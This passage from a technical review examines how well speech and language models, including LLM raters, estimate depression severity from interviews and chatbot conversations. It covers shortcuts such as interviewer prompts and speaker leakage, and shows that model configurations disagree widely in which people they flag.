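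*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest AUC. The researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot that draws on methods from psychotherapy. Users filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation. The researchers then fine-tuned an open language model, Qwen 3.5 27B, to estimate each person's total PHQ-9 score from their first week of messages.

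Few Ash users had low scores, so the researchers used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate scores from the conversations of users who had not filled in the questionnaire. They added the 521 with estimates below 10 to the training data. Their own partly trained model then estimated scores for another 1,892 users. These additions improved results on the test group only slightly, raising the AUC from 0.87 to 0.88 and lowering the mean absolute error from 4.07 to 3.98, so most of the performance came from the 3,111 conversations with real scores.

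Tieleman and colleagues tested their model on 422 held-out users. Its estimates correlated with true scores at 0.67, and at a threshold of 10 it had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.64. When they left out the question about suicidal thoughts, so that the target was the PHQ-8, the AUC was 0.85 and the error was 3.76 points. This is about what the best text systems achieve on DAIC interviews, although Tieleman and colleagues used no scripted questions about symptoms.

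People come to Ash for help, and 82% of those who completed the form scored 10 or more, which raises the share of flags that are correct. Flagging every user in the test group would have been right 80% of the time, compared with 91% for the model's flags. Nearly three quarters of the positive cases in the test group scored 15 or more, and they are presumably easier to recognise than people who score 10 or 11. But most of the negative cases had mild symptoms rather than none, which makes them harder to tell apart from the positive cases.

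The model does worst on people with few symptoms. Of the 29 test users whose true scores were in the lowest range, it placed only one in that range and scored ten at 10 or above. It overestimated the group's scores by more than six points on average. In the general population, most people would be in the lowest range. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag about 408 of every 1,000 people in the telephone survey, 79 of them correctly.

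Tieleman and colleagues attribute some of the errors to the questionnaire. They had another language model check 750 conversations from the training data for statements that contradicted the person's answers on the form. It found contradictions in 10% of the conversations, and in 33% among users with the lowest scores. Some people who mark "not at all" throughout evidently go on to describe real difficulties, and a speech or text system might detect what the form missed. However, a contradiction flagged by a model is not a diagnosis, and nobody interviewed these users to check whether the questionnaire or the model was right.

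Testing on unseen users shows that the model can rank new customers of the same service who were willing to complete a questionnaire and write at least ten messages. The model is meant for people who don't complete the questionnaire, and Tieleman and colleagues point out that those who do are not a random subset. The model's input includes Ash's replies as well as the user's messages, so it could pick up cues from how the chatbot responds, much as models trained on DAIC can from Ellie's lines. The authors all hold equity in the company. Neither the conversations nor the code is public, so outside researchers can't check the figures or try the model on another service.

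The circularity objection applies less to this setting than to the DAIC interviews, because the conversations would have taken place anyway. The same is true of calls between health insurers and their members. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested a model of speech and language in that setting, and has co-authors from the company Ellipsis Health.

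## Controlled experiments: what the models respond to

A model can score well on people it has never heard by picking up signs of depression or by using a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in one set of recordings but has no link to the condition elsewhere. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, so they change one thing in the input or the training data, keep the rest fixed, and measure how much the results change. They have done this with the interviewer's words, the speakers' identities and the topic of conversation.

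### Ellie's lines alone

In *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues trained two kinds of text model, each in one version that received only the participants' answers and another that received only Ellie's prompts. One kind was Longformer, a relative of BERT that can process a whole interview at once. The other was a graph network, which links each interview to the words in it and learns how strongly each word points to depression. They calculated F1 scores for all four models on the 35 people in the development group, 12 of whom had positive labels.

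| Model | Input | Macro-F1 | Errors among 35 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participants' answers | 0.72 | 9 |
| Longformer | Ellie's prompts | 0.84 | 5 |
| Graph network | Participants' answers | 0.85 | 5 |
| Graph network | Ellie's prompts | 0.88 | 4 |

A lead of one person, or even four, doesn't establish that Ellie's lines are the better input. It is surprising that they are enough to classify participants at all, since Ellie speaks about 190 words per interview, from a vocabulary of 232, and none of them describe the participant's mood.

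Ellie's follow-up questions depend on the participant's answers. She may ask anyone whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression, but she asks "how long ago were you diagnosed" only if they say yes. "Do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop" also depend on earlier answers. A model that receives only Ellie's side of the conversation therefore gets information about the participant's answers from her questions. In one interview, the graph network based its decision on four questions and gave no weight to whether Ellie asked if the participant had ever been diagnosed, a question she also asks people who say no.

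Most of these questions come late in the interview. Longformer did as well with the second half of Ellie's lines as with all of them (0.84), but its score fell to 0.60 with only the first half. The participants' words that the graph network used were spread across the whole conversation. Burdisso and colleagues then used the shortcut deliberately, flagging people only when both versions of the graph network agreed. This gave a macro-F1 of 0.90, the best result reported until then from the text of these interviews.

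The participant in the example was diagnosed at about age ten and gave up therapy as a teenager. Past treatment and current symptoms often go together, but the PHQ-8 covers only the past two weeks. A model that relies on the therapy questions would tend to flag people who have recovered. It would also tend to miss people in a first episode who have never seen a therapist, the group that screening is largely meant to find.

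Watawana and colleagues ran the same comparison on three sets of interviews. The table gives macro-F1.

| Interviews | Model | Participant only | Interviewer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, average of five splits | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development group | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC, development group | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
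| | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test group | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, test group | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Results were more mixed on the test groups than on the development groups, which the researchers had also used to choose each model's settings. On the DAIC-WOZ test group, Longformer did clearly better with the participants' words than with Ellie's. On the E-DAIC test group, it did better with Ellie's words, but the graph network's F1 for depressed people was higher with the participants' words (0.47 against 0.33). The shortcut exists, but it is less reliable on new interviews than a score of 0.88 suggests.

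No operator steered the sessions in the E-DAIC test group, so Longformer's advantage there (0.56 against 0.40) probably comes from the software's branching. In both American sets, the graph network relied mainly on three prompts: how the person copes, whether they still go to therapy, and whether they find therapy useful.

The score of 0.98 on ANDROIDS is harder to explain, because the Italian interviewers were told to say as little as possible. Watawana and colleagues trace it to prompts about family, the past week and work. Perhaps the interviewers knew who the patients were and spoke to them differently. Transcription errors could also contribute, since software transcribed the interviewers' lines for ANDROIDS and E-DAIC. One E-DAIC transcript has Ellie saying "Thanks for watching!", which is almost certainly a recognition error. If such errors are more common in one group's recordings,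 a model can use them to tell the groups apart.

A model needs training on the labels to predict depression well from Ellie's lines. Lin's language models, which had no such training, reached a median AUC of only 0.59 from her lines alone.

### The owner of the voice

In DAIC-WOZ, each person has one interview and one label, so all clips of a person's voice share that label. If clips of the same person are in both the training and the test data, a model can learn to recognize the voice and repeat the label. Yeh and colleagues measured how much this speaker leakage inflates accuracy.

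They cut the participants' speech into 6,545 clips of five utterances each. They set aside 38 speakers with 1,428 clips and used half of each speaker's clips, 714 in total, as the test set. One training set had 5,117 clips from the other 151 speakers. The second was the same size but included the remaining 714 clips from the 38 test speakers, about 19 per person. The test set and the amount of training data were therefore identical, and the only difference was whether the test speakers also appeared in the training data.

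| Model, with its speech network adjusted in training | Speakers correctly identified | Accuracy with overlap | Accuracy without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 91% | 97.65% | 58.74% |
| The same, trained to discard identity | 67% | 94.78% | 62.36% |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers combined | 95% | 98.31% | 70.31% |
| The same, trained to discard identity | 89% | 96.49% | 66.57% |
| XLS-R plus standard voice measurements | 5% | 66.99% | 58.68% |
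| The same, trained to discard identity | 10% | 54.76% | 54.76% |

The basic wav2vec 2.0 model classified about 697 clips correctly when the test speakers were also in its training data, and about 419 when they were not. A model that always gave the more common answer would get 391 right, only about 28 fewer than 419. The baseline of 391 is inferred from the last model in the table, which has the same accuracy in both conditions and a reported F1 of 0.7077. That is exactly the F1 a model would get by putting every clip in a class that makes up 54.76% of the test set.

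The percentages are shares of clips, and the 714 clips come from only 38 people. The accuracies on unseen speakers are therefore imprecise, and the 70.31% may partly reflect which speakers were in the test set. The gap between the two conditions is much too large for that explanation, and it was widest in the models that recognized speakers best. XLS-R, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, could hardly tell the speakers apart in this setup and gained only about eight points from the overlap.

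#### Training a model to discard identity

Yeh and colleagues also tried to remove the speaker's identity with *adversarial training*. Two classifiers work from the same internal representation of a clip. One predicts depression and the other predicts who is speaking. The speaker classifier learns in the usual way, by reducing its own errors. The network that produces the representation learns to reduce

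depression error − λ × speaker error

where λ sets how much identity matters. Because of the minus sign, this network improves by making the speaker classifier fail. In practice, developers let the corrections from the speaker classifier pass backwards through the system and flip their sign before they reach the shared network. If the method worked perfectly, the representation would keep what is useful for detecting depression and nothing that gives the speaker away.

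For the basic wav2vec 2.0 model, the gap between the two conditions shrank from 39 points to 32. Speaker identification accuracy fell to 67%, but guessing among 38 people would give 2.6%, so much of the information about speaker identity remained. On unseen speakers, the method raised accuracy in three of the six model setups that Yeh and colleagues tried and lowered it in the other three.

A more fundamental obstacle to closing the gap is that each person has only one label. Any information about the label also narrows down who is speaking, because it rules out everyone with the other label. A representation that revealed nothing about the speaker's identity would therefore reveal nothing about depression either. In principle, a model could still discard much of the identity information, since a yes/no label only sorts people into two groups, while a voice can identify one person among 151.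 But when each person is recorded only once, a network can't separate the differences between voices that come from depression from those that come from anatomy or the microphone.

Earlier studies had more encouraging results. In *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement* (2022), adversarial training improved depression detection for every type of input tried. In *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals* (2023), Wang, Ravi and Alwan applied more adversarial pressure to the early layers of the network than to the later ones. They halved the accuracy of speaker identification and reached an F1 of 0.73 on DAIC-WOZ. Some of the information that identifies a speaker is evidently useless for detecting depression, and removing it can help, but neither result implies that all of it can be removed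 without hurting detection.

Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023), in *Manifestation of depression in speech*, argue that the vocal features that identify a speaker overlap with those that reflect depression. They detected depression using voice descriptions from networks that had been trained, without depression labels, to tell large numbers of ordinary speakers apart. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data. On DAIC-WOZ, balanced accuracy was 0.63 with these descriptions, 0.56 with standard acoustic measurements and 0.66 with both. In 65 people they recorded repeatedly, changes in the severity of depression also affected how well software recognized the speaker.

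If they are right, removing identity would also remove some of the evidence. But their gains are small. A balanced accuracy of 0.66 is a Youden's J of 0.32. Such descriptions also reflect age and sex. For the PHQ-8 total, the best root mean square error was 6.01 points, the same as the standard deviation of the scores, so the estimates were no more accurate than assigning everyone the average score.

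#### Sounds other than the voice

Models can still rely on shortcuts when no speaker appears in both the training and test data. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained models on E-DAIC with this kind of split. The models received the full recording, only the first second, or only the stretches where software detected no speech. In 84% of the recordings, the software detected no speech in the first second. With wav2vec 2.0, the weighted F1 was 0.74 in all three conditions.

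This may mean that background noise reveals the label, but the evidence is weak. Jouaiti and Ma count 66 positive labels among the 275 participants (Ishikawa and Duke count 86). With 66, a model that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66, and some of Jouaiti and Ma's results are no higher. It is safer to conclude that these models gained nothing from hearing the participants speak. The test is more informative for a set of stuttering recordings, where the models used silence alone to identify where each recording was made, scoring up to 0.89.

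### Steady voices and changing moods

Speaker leakage raises test scores because a person's voice is consistent. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the consistent part of a voice is also related to symptoms. *Prosody* is the melody, loudness and rhythm of speech. Software located every word in the recordings and measured its average pitch, pitch range, loudness and duration, adjusting the duration for the number of syllables.

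The first test was whether people say particular words in a characteristic way, beyond their general way of speaking. In recordings of nine people acting out the same 350 sentences in five emotions, such habits hardly recurred from one sentence to another (0.01 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect recurrence). Averages over many words were far more stable. Agreement between two halves of a person's speech was 0.73 to 0.90 in podcasts, even though the halves came from different episodes, and 0.84 to 0.996 in DAIC-WOZ. Average pitch and loudness reached 0.80 within 10 to 20 words.

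The researchers looked at the symptom scores only after the measurements had passed these checks, so they couldn't favor measurements that happened to correlate with depression. Among the 189 DAIC-WOZ participants, none of the four measurements correlated with the PHQ-8 more strongly than 0.044. A small study can miss a real correlation, so they also calculated which correlations the data rule out, which in DAIC-WOZ are those of 0.16 or more. Earlier studies that followed depressed patients over time found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 for single voice measurements, so the lower end of that range remains possible.

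A second set of recordings comes from 219 responders to the World Trade Center attack. They kept video diaries for up to 90 days and rated their post-traumatic stress symptoms each day, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves over time. Across 5,311 days, none of the four measurements correlated with that day's symptoms more strongly than 0.04. Because the ratings covered post-traumatic stress, the study might have missed a pattern specific to depression.

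The study did not test learned representations such as wav2vec 2.0, or measure delays before answering, or pauses, which Menne and colleagues had found consistent across two hospitals. Its correlations for average pitch also combine men and women, whose voices differ in pitch by much more than depression is likely to change them, and this could hide a small effect. Even so, the four measurements are very well suited to recognizing speakers and almost useless for estimating PHQ-8 scores. If the same speakers appear in the training and test data, a model given these measurements is likely to learn to recognize speakers rather than depression.

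### Passages with and without symptoms

Ishikawa and Duke tested how much the topic matters to depression models by comparing different parts of the same person's interview. A language model rated each chunk of a participant's speech from 0, for nothing related to depression, to 3, for direct or repeated talk of the speaker's own symptoms. It also labelled each chunk as about the speaker, about someone else, general, or a denial. Ishikawa and Duke fixed these rules in advance, grouped the chunks into symptom-heavy and symptom-light passages, and dropped the ones in between. They then ran the depression models on both kinds of passage.

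Each person has one PHQ-8 score, so a model that detected a lasting quality of someone's speech would give similar results for both passages. The text model's probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average for the symptom-heavy passages, while the audio model's probability barely changed (−0.004). Across the 132 people with usable passages in both forms, the text model's change was larger than the audio model's in all five training runs.

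The increase can't have come only from the 86 of the 275 people who had positive labels. Even if each of their probabilities had risen from 0 to 1, the average increase over everyone would have been 0.31. The probabilities for the other 189 people must therefore have risen by at least 0.16 on average. The model scored people as more depressed when they talked about symptoms, whether or not their questionnaire scores were above the cutoff.

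Some of this is built into the test, because one language-based system picked out passages that sound depressed and another language-based system then rated them as more depressed. The flat audio result is also ambiguous. An audio model that ignored the topic and tracked the speaker's mood would produce it, but so would one that responded to nothing. SIGMA's sound-only version had almost no relation to the PHQ-8 total on the same interviews, which makes the second explanation more likely.

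### Is listening for symptoms a flaw?

Clinicians also rely on what patients tell them about their symptoms. Ishikawa and Duke themselves write that such a signal is "not necessarily invalid", and some developers deliberately build it in. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) describes a system for social media posts that first estimates an answer to each PHQ-9 question and then uses only those estimates to decide whether the writer is depressed. The developers freeze the symptom detectors so that later training can't change what they detect.

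Some people with depression keep their conversation cheerful or neutral, and a system that relies on gloomy words will miss them. In *DepFlow*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 9,234 utterances from the DAIC-WOZ training group as positive, neutral or negative. In the depressed group, 36.2% were negative and 30.0% positive. In the other group, 30.2% were negative and 35.2% positive. They call this a strong link between wording and label, but a difference of six points in negative utterances is modest, and the depressed group still said many positive things.

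Another objection is that interviews often collect the same answers that the system then predicts. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, tested what happens without this overlap. They interviewed 110 people at an American university twice. The first interview was a life history, covering education, relationships, health, daily habits and plans. The second asked ten questions on the formal criteria for depression, and the number of "yes" answers was the score to predict. Three language models estimated that score from each transcript.

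| Correlation of the language models' estimates with | From the symptom interview | From the life history |
|---|---|---|
| Number of symptoms in the symptom interview | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.56 to 0.63 |
| Self-reported PHQ-9 score | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.55 |

The first figure in the table is close to perfect because the models are marking the same answers that the interviewer marked. They can therefore act as a second scorer, which is useful but is not the same as detecting depression. The advantage disappears when the target is a questionnaire that the participants filled in separately. The symptom count correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.58, so a model that reproduces the count with a correlation of 0.90 should correlate with the PHQ-9 at about 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.52, as the models did.

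The life-history result gives more support to the other side of the argument. The models predicted PHQ-9 scores about as well from an ordinary conversation about school, friends and health as from ten direct questions about symptoms. The life history did include questions on sleep and appetite, but leaving out either symptom changed the correlations very little. Systems that process everyday conversation can apparently detect a good deal about depression without a symptom checklist, at least among students.

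The models' errors show where this approach falls short of a clinical interview. When GPT-4 Turbo rated a symptom as present from the life histories, it was correct only 37% of the time. It often mistook past distress for current distress, and one false positive came from a mention of mental illness in the family. Other errors arose because the conversation left out details that a clinician who needed them would have asked for. One student described a healthy diet and no fussiness about food, so the model reasonably inferred a normal appetite, but the same student reported a change in appetite in the symptom interview.

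A model's reliance on symptom talk is therefore a flaw if the developer claims to detect depression that people haven't disclosed, but not if the tool is meant to summarize what a patient has said and point a clinician to the relevant passages.

### Which faults better data handling can fix

Speaker leakage is the easiest problem to repair. Developers have to divide the participants into groups before they cut up the recordings. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) describes a standard procedure that keeps all of a person's clips in the same group and gives each group a similar share of depressed people. The study used 60% of participants for training, 20% for choosing a version of the model and 20% for a single final test. Leakage also affects results in other languages. In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection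 from Speech*, it raised the F1 score on Mandarin recordings by 0.23.

Removing the interviewer's lines removes most of the prompt shortcut, but participants' answers can still reveal what they were asked. Someone who says "I haven't gone to therapy since I was a teenager" has clearly answered a question about therapy, which Ellie asks only some people. A future data set could avoid this by asking everyone the same questions in the same order. For existing recordings, researchers could use a language model that hasn't been trained on them, like the one in Ishikawa and Duke's system, because it can't learn which of Ellie's prompts go with high scores. It can still infer a past diagnosis from "how long ago were you diagnosed", as any listener would.

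Differences in recording conditions are harder to correct afterwards. Jouaiti and Ma found that removing background noise raised scores in some tests and lowered them in others. It is more dependable to record patients and volunteers in the same rooms with the same equipment, and to report how well a model does on silence alone. If a model is as accurate on silence as on speech, its accuracy isn't evidence that it detects depression from the voice.

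Some problems would remain even with perfect data handling. Separating a person's usual voice from the effect of depression requires recordings of the same people when they are depressed and when they are well, but DAIC has only one interview per person. Transcripts also can't contain symptoms that the speaker never mentions. DepFlow tried to address this second limit by generating artificial speech that combined depressed-sounding voices with cheerful or neutral words, then adding it to the training data of three voice-based detectors. Macro-F1 on the DAIC-WOZ test set rose for all three, from 0.48–0.53 to 0.53–0.58. However, each detector found fewer than half of the people with positive labels, and the test did not separately evaluate people who hide their depression.

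## Repeated ratings of the same interview by language models

Language models not trained on the interviews avoid speaker leakage, but their ratings still depend on the developer's choice of model, prompt wording and method of converting answers into numbers. Lin measured how much these choices matter by having hundreds of differently configured models rate the same people.

### 880 raters for 189 interviews

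Lin treated each combination of model, prompt wording, transcript version, answer format and scoring method as a separate rater. The study used 11 open models, five prompt wordings and two versions of the transcript, one with only the participant's words and one with the whole conversation. Some raters scored each of the eight PHQ-8 symptoms, using digits from 0 to 3, letters from A to D, or the same letters with their meanings reversed. Others gave a single total. Lin turned every answer into a score in two ways, by taking the most likely answer and by calculating the expected score. This gives 40 ways for each model to rate each transcript version, or 880 raters in total.

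Lin registered seven predictions and fixed the analysis code before comparing any rating with the questionnaires, then repeated the procedure unchanged on 86 E-DAIC interviews with the autonomous Ellie. Five of the seven predictions held on the original 189 interviews. Lin could test six of them on the new interviews, and five held. The analyses of recalibration and of equal numbers of flags are exploratory because Lin added them later.

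One participant had a PHQ-8 score of 5, well below the cutoff of 10, yet half of the 880 raters screened that person as positive. No participant got the same decision from every rater. Because some raters performed poorly (AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.88), Lin also looked at the 540 with an AUC of at least 0.70. Two of these raters, drawn at random, disagreed on 40% of participants, and the rate was the same for the new interviews.

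The 40% figure depends on which raters are included. It was 31% among the 44 raters with conventional settings (a prompt using the questionnaire's own instructions or a psychiatrist's role, ratings given as digits, expected scores, and symptom scores added up). It was 12% among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70, but a developer can identify those raters only by checking their decisions against questionnaires.

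### Dividing the variation between person and rater

Lin used generalizability analysis to work out how much of the variation in scores comes from the people and how much from the raters. Suppose rater A gives two people scores of 5 and 9, and rater B gives them 13 and 17. The overall average is 11. The people's averages, 9 and 13, are each 2 points from 11, and the raters' averages, 7 and 15, are each 4 points from it. Squaring these distances gives 4 for the people and 16 for the raters, so the choice of rater accounts for 80% of the variation, even though both raters agree that the second person is 4 points worse than the first. If B had given 17 and 13 instead, the raters would also disagree about who was worse, and that disagreement would count as an interaction between person and rater.

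Lin applied this to the 330 raters that added up expected scores for the eight symptoms.

| Source of variation in scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of model | 30.0% |
| Model and answer format in combination | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between people | 10.5% |
| Person and model in combination | 8.1% |
| Wording of the request | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| All other combinations | 22.0% |

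Model choice explained 2.8 times as much of the variation in ratings as stable differences between people. All components involving the person together explained only 31%. In the 86 new interviews, the gap was smaller, with the model explaining 26.2% of the variation and the person 13.0%.

These shares depend on Lin's mix of models and participants. The model's share would be smaller in a pool of very similar models, and the person's share would probably be larger in a sample with more severely depressed people. Lin checked whether the ratio depended on one developer's models by leaving out each developer in turn, and it stayed between 1.9 and 6.3.

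Averaging over raters makes both the ranking of people and their scores more reliable, but the ranking remains much more reliable than the scores. With one model, wording and answer format, reliability was 0.37 for the ranking and 0.11 for the scores, where 1 is perfect. Averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised these to 0.85 and 0.55.

### Equal AUCs, unequal numbers of flags

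AUC measures only how well a rater ranks people, so it doesn't show whether all of the scores are too high or too low. Lin calls the average amount by which a rater overestimates PHQ-8 scores its *offset*. If five people have true scores of 2, 5, 8, 11 and 15, the last two should screen positive. A rater with an offset of −2 gives them 0, 3, 6, 9 and 13, and misses one of the two positives. A rater with an offset of +6 gives them 8, 11, 14, 17 and 21, and flags both positives but also two of the three negatives. Both raters rank the five people perfectly, so both have an AUC of 1.

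Real models behave similarly. Lin compared the typical configurations of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people like those in DAIC-WOZ, 30 of whom have positive labels, the results would be:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Correct flags | 16 | 29 |
| False flags | 8 | 51 |
| Positive labels missed | 14 | 1 |

Lin picked this pair because it showed the largest difference between models with nearly equal AUCs. Two acceptable raters whose AUCs were within 0.02 of each other typically differed by 28 percentage points in the share they flagged.

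Across the raters, the offset explained 91% of the variation in the share of people flagged. Near the middle of the range, 13 more people per 100 were flagged for each extra point of over-rating. Part of this relationship is automatic, as Lin acknowledges, because the offset and the flags come from the same scores. Larger models ranked people better but were no better calibrated.

### How many people and which people

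Two raters can disagree because they flag different numbers of people or because they flag different people. If Qwen flags 24 people in 100 and Mistral flags 80, they disagree about at least 56 people, and about exactly 56 if Mistral flags everyone Qwen flags. If Mistral does not flag 3 of Qwen's 24, it flags 59 people whom Qwen does not, and they disagree about 62. In general, the number of people they disagree about is the difference between the numbers they flag plus twice the size of the smaller group that only one rater flags.

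At the cutoff of 10, 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement between acceptable raters were unavoidable because the raters flagged different shares of people. Lenient raters flagged most of the people whom strict raters flagged, and many others. Almost half of the disagreement concerned people with PHQ-8 scores of 4 or less, whom acceptable raters flagged 35% of the time.

Lin made each rater flag exactly as many people as had positive labels, starting from its highest score. Two acceptable raters still disagreed about 18% of participants, or 20% in the new interviews, so raters differ in how they rank people as well as in where they draw the line. If each rater flags 30 of 100 people, disagreement about 18 means that each flags 9 people the other does not, or 30% of its list. A clinic with a fixed number of assessment appointments would therefore invite quite different people depending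 on the software. When the raters flagged equal numbers of people, the disagreement moved to people with higher PHQ-8 scores.

### Resetting the cutoff with 40 labelled people

If much of the disagreement comes from offsets, a clinic could correct that part by giving the questionnaire to some of its own patients and adjusting each rater's cutoff. Lin simulated this 200 times. Each time, Lin used labels from 40 randomly chosen participants to set a new cutoff for raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 among those 40, then tested the raters on everyone else.

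| Rule for the cutoff | Disagreement between two raters | Accuracy | Median sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it at 10 | 40% | 61% | 83% |
| Flag the same share as among the 40 | 20% | 75% | 56% |
| Fit a straight line from rating to PHQ-8 | 16% | 75% | 42% |
| Keep at least 80% of the positives among the 40 | 27% | 68% | 78% |

Matching the share of positives halved the disagreement, to 20%. This is close to the figure for equal numbers of flags, as expected, because moving a cutoff doesn't change the order in which a rater ranks people.

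The recalibrated raters were only five percentage points more accurate than a rule that classified everyone as negative, which would have been right about 70% of the time. Recalibration also made them miss more of the positives. The straight-line rule had the lowest disagreement partly because its raters agreed on negative ratings for people they should have flagged.

A correction may not carry over to another setting. When Lin subtracted each rater's DAIC-WOZ offset from its scores on the new interviews, the median share of participants flagged fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% had positive labels. Reusing the recalibrated cutoffs worked better, flagging 37%. Both sets of interviews come from the same laboratory, so a clinic with different patients and a different interviewer would have to check any correction itself.

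A majority vote of the recalibrated raters raised accuracy to 78%. Accuracy was 86% for the 71% of participants on whom at least four fifths of the raters agreed, but these were disproportionately people with negative labels who were easy to classify. On average, the raters fell short of that agreement on 21 of the 45 people with positive labels and only 22 of the 104 with negative ones.

### Letters, trauma symptoms and differences between groups

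Some of the choices that changed decisions have no clinical meaning. One of Lin's formats defined A as "not at all" and D as "nearly every day", and another reversed these definitions. The reversal typically changed a model's median share of positive screens by 21 percentage points, and at most by 85. The table compares pairs of raters that differ in only one choice.

| Choice changed | Decisions changed at the cutoff of 10 | Decisions changed with equal numbers of flags |
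|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| Instruction to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
| Whole conversation instead of participant's words | 11% | 17% |
| Instruction to answer as a psychiatrist | 7% | 8% |

Digits are the safer format for ratings, with a median AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for letters and 0.66 for reversed letters. A model may favor the letter A whatever it means, which would raise scores with one order of the letters and lower them with the other. Checking whether a model's eight answers were consistent with each other would not have exposed such problems, because internal consistency was high (a median of 0.91) and unrelated to AUC across raters.

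Lin also checked whether the ratings were specific to depression. Only 4% of raters gave ratings that correlated significantly more strongly with the PHQ-8 than with the checklist of post-traumatic stress symptoms that participants also filled in. This doesn't show that the models confuse the two conditions, because participants' scores on the two questionnaires correlate at 0.84. Still, among people who scored below 10 on the PHQ-8, those with more trauma symptoms got more flags than their PHQ-8 scores predicted. These flags may reflect general distress, or depression that the PHQ-8 missed. People who talked more also got more flags at the same PHQ-8 score.

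A researcher who used one of these raters to compare groups could easily get a misleading answer. Women's PHQ-8 scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher than men's, a difference that could be due to chance. But 16% of the raters scored men higher, and the scores from 14% showed a statistically significant difference between the sexes, which the PHQ-8 scores did not.

### Larger models and trained raters

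Lin's models had to run on a local computer, so they had at most 21 billion parameters (the adjustable values that a network learns), and nine of the 11 had about 8 billion or fewer. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. These limits on size and reasoning probably made them worse raters than current systems.

Studies of larger models report much better agreement with human raters. Kebe, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *LLAMADRS*, tested 25 open models with up to 400 billion parameters on 541 interviews with psychiatric inpatients. Trained research assistants had scored the patients on the MADRS, a clinician-rated scale of ten symptoms, each scored from 0 to 6. When the models rated each symptom separately and software added up the scores, most models' totals were on average within 6 points of the assistant's, out of a possible 60, and the best model's were within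 3.6. Llama 3.1 8B, which Lin also used, was off by 8.3.

*The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same accuracy in three large models from different companies. On 251 clinical trial interviews, the total scores from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B all correlated at about 0.85 with expert reviewers' totals, with average errors of about 4 points.

Models can rate interviews for clinical scales more easily than conversations with Ellie, because they score the same answers as the human rater, as in Li, Hussain and colleagues' symptom interviews. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* reports an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect) of 0.73 between a model and human raters on semi-structured psychiatric interviews, similar to the 0.70 reported between humans. The model did worse on unstructured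 conversations, and its scores for them were too low.

A model's ratings can correlate highly with experts' ratings and still be consistently too high or too low. In *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, rated 204 clinical interviews on the HAMD-17, without its two items on slowed and agitated movement. Their totals correlated with the experts' at 0.80 to 0.85. Claude Sonnet scored 0.83 on an agreement coefficient that ignores a constant difference between model and expert, and 0.76 on one that penalizes it. Together with its root mean square error of 4.7 points, these coefficients imply an offset of nearly 3 points. The same calculation gives about 2 points for Gemini 3 Pro and less than 1 for GPT OSS, an open model, so the more capable models did not have smaller offsets. Adding experts' notes on how to score difficult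 cases reduced the average error of GPT OSS from 3.2 to 2.7 points but raised Gemini's from 3.3 to 3.8.

Fodor and colleagues' results also show that a correlation of 0.85 may guarantee little about individual ratings. They used model scores to look for trial interviews that a clinician had scored badly. Each test included 305 interviews, 30 of which reviewers had judged faulty. When their software compared the clinicians' scores with the reviewers' own, it found 24 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 12 others. With GPT-4.1's scores instead, it found about 8 and wrongly flagged about 52, hardly better than picking at random. The reviewers' scores had a built-in advantage, since the faulty label depended partly on how far the clinician's scores were from theirs.

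Evidence from the DAIC interviews also suggests that language models' scores can be systematically biased. The 120-billion-parameter model that Ishikawa and Duke used on E-DAIC ranked people well but needed an unusually low cutoff, and Chen and Peng adjust the scores from their 72-billion-parameter model to correct for possible bias in the item scores.

Nobody yet knows whether two large models, each set up sensibly, would disagree about 40% of people, 20% or fewer. Lin doesn't settle this, and none of these other studies crossed models with wordings, formats and scoring rules as Lin did. The frontier models in those studies date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

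### Disagreement among clinicians

Clinicians disagree about depression too. In field trials for the DSM-5, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, and researchers measured their agreement with *kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

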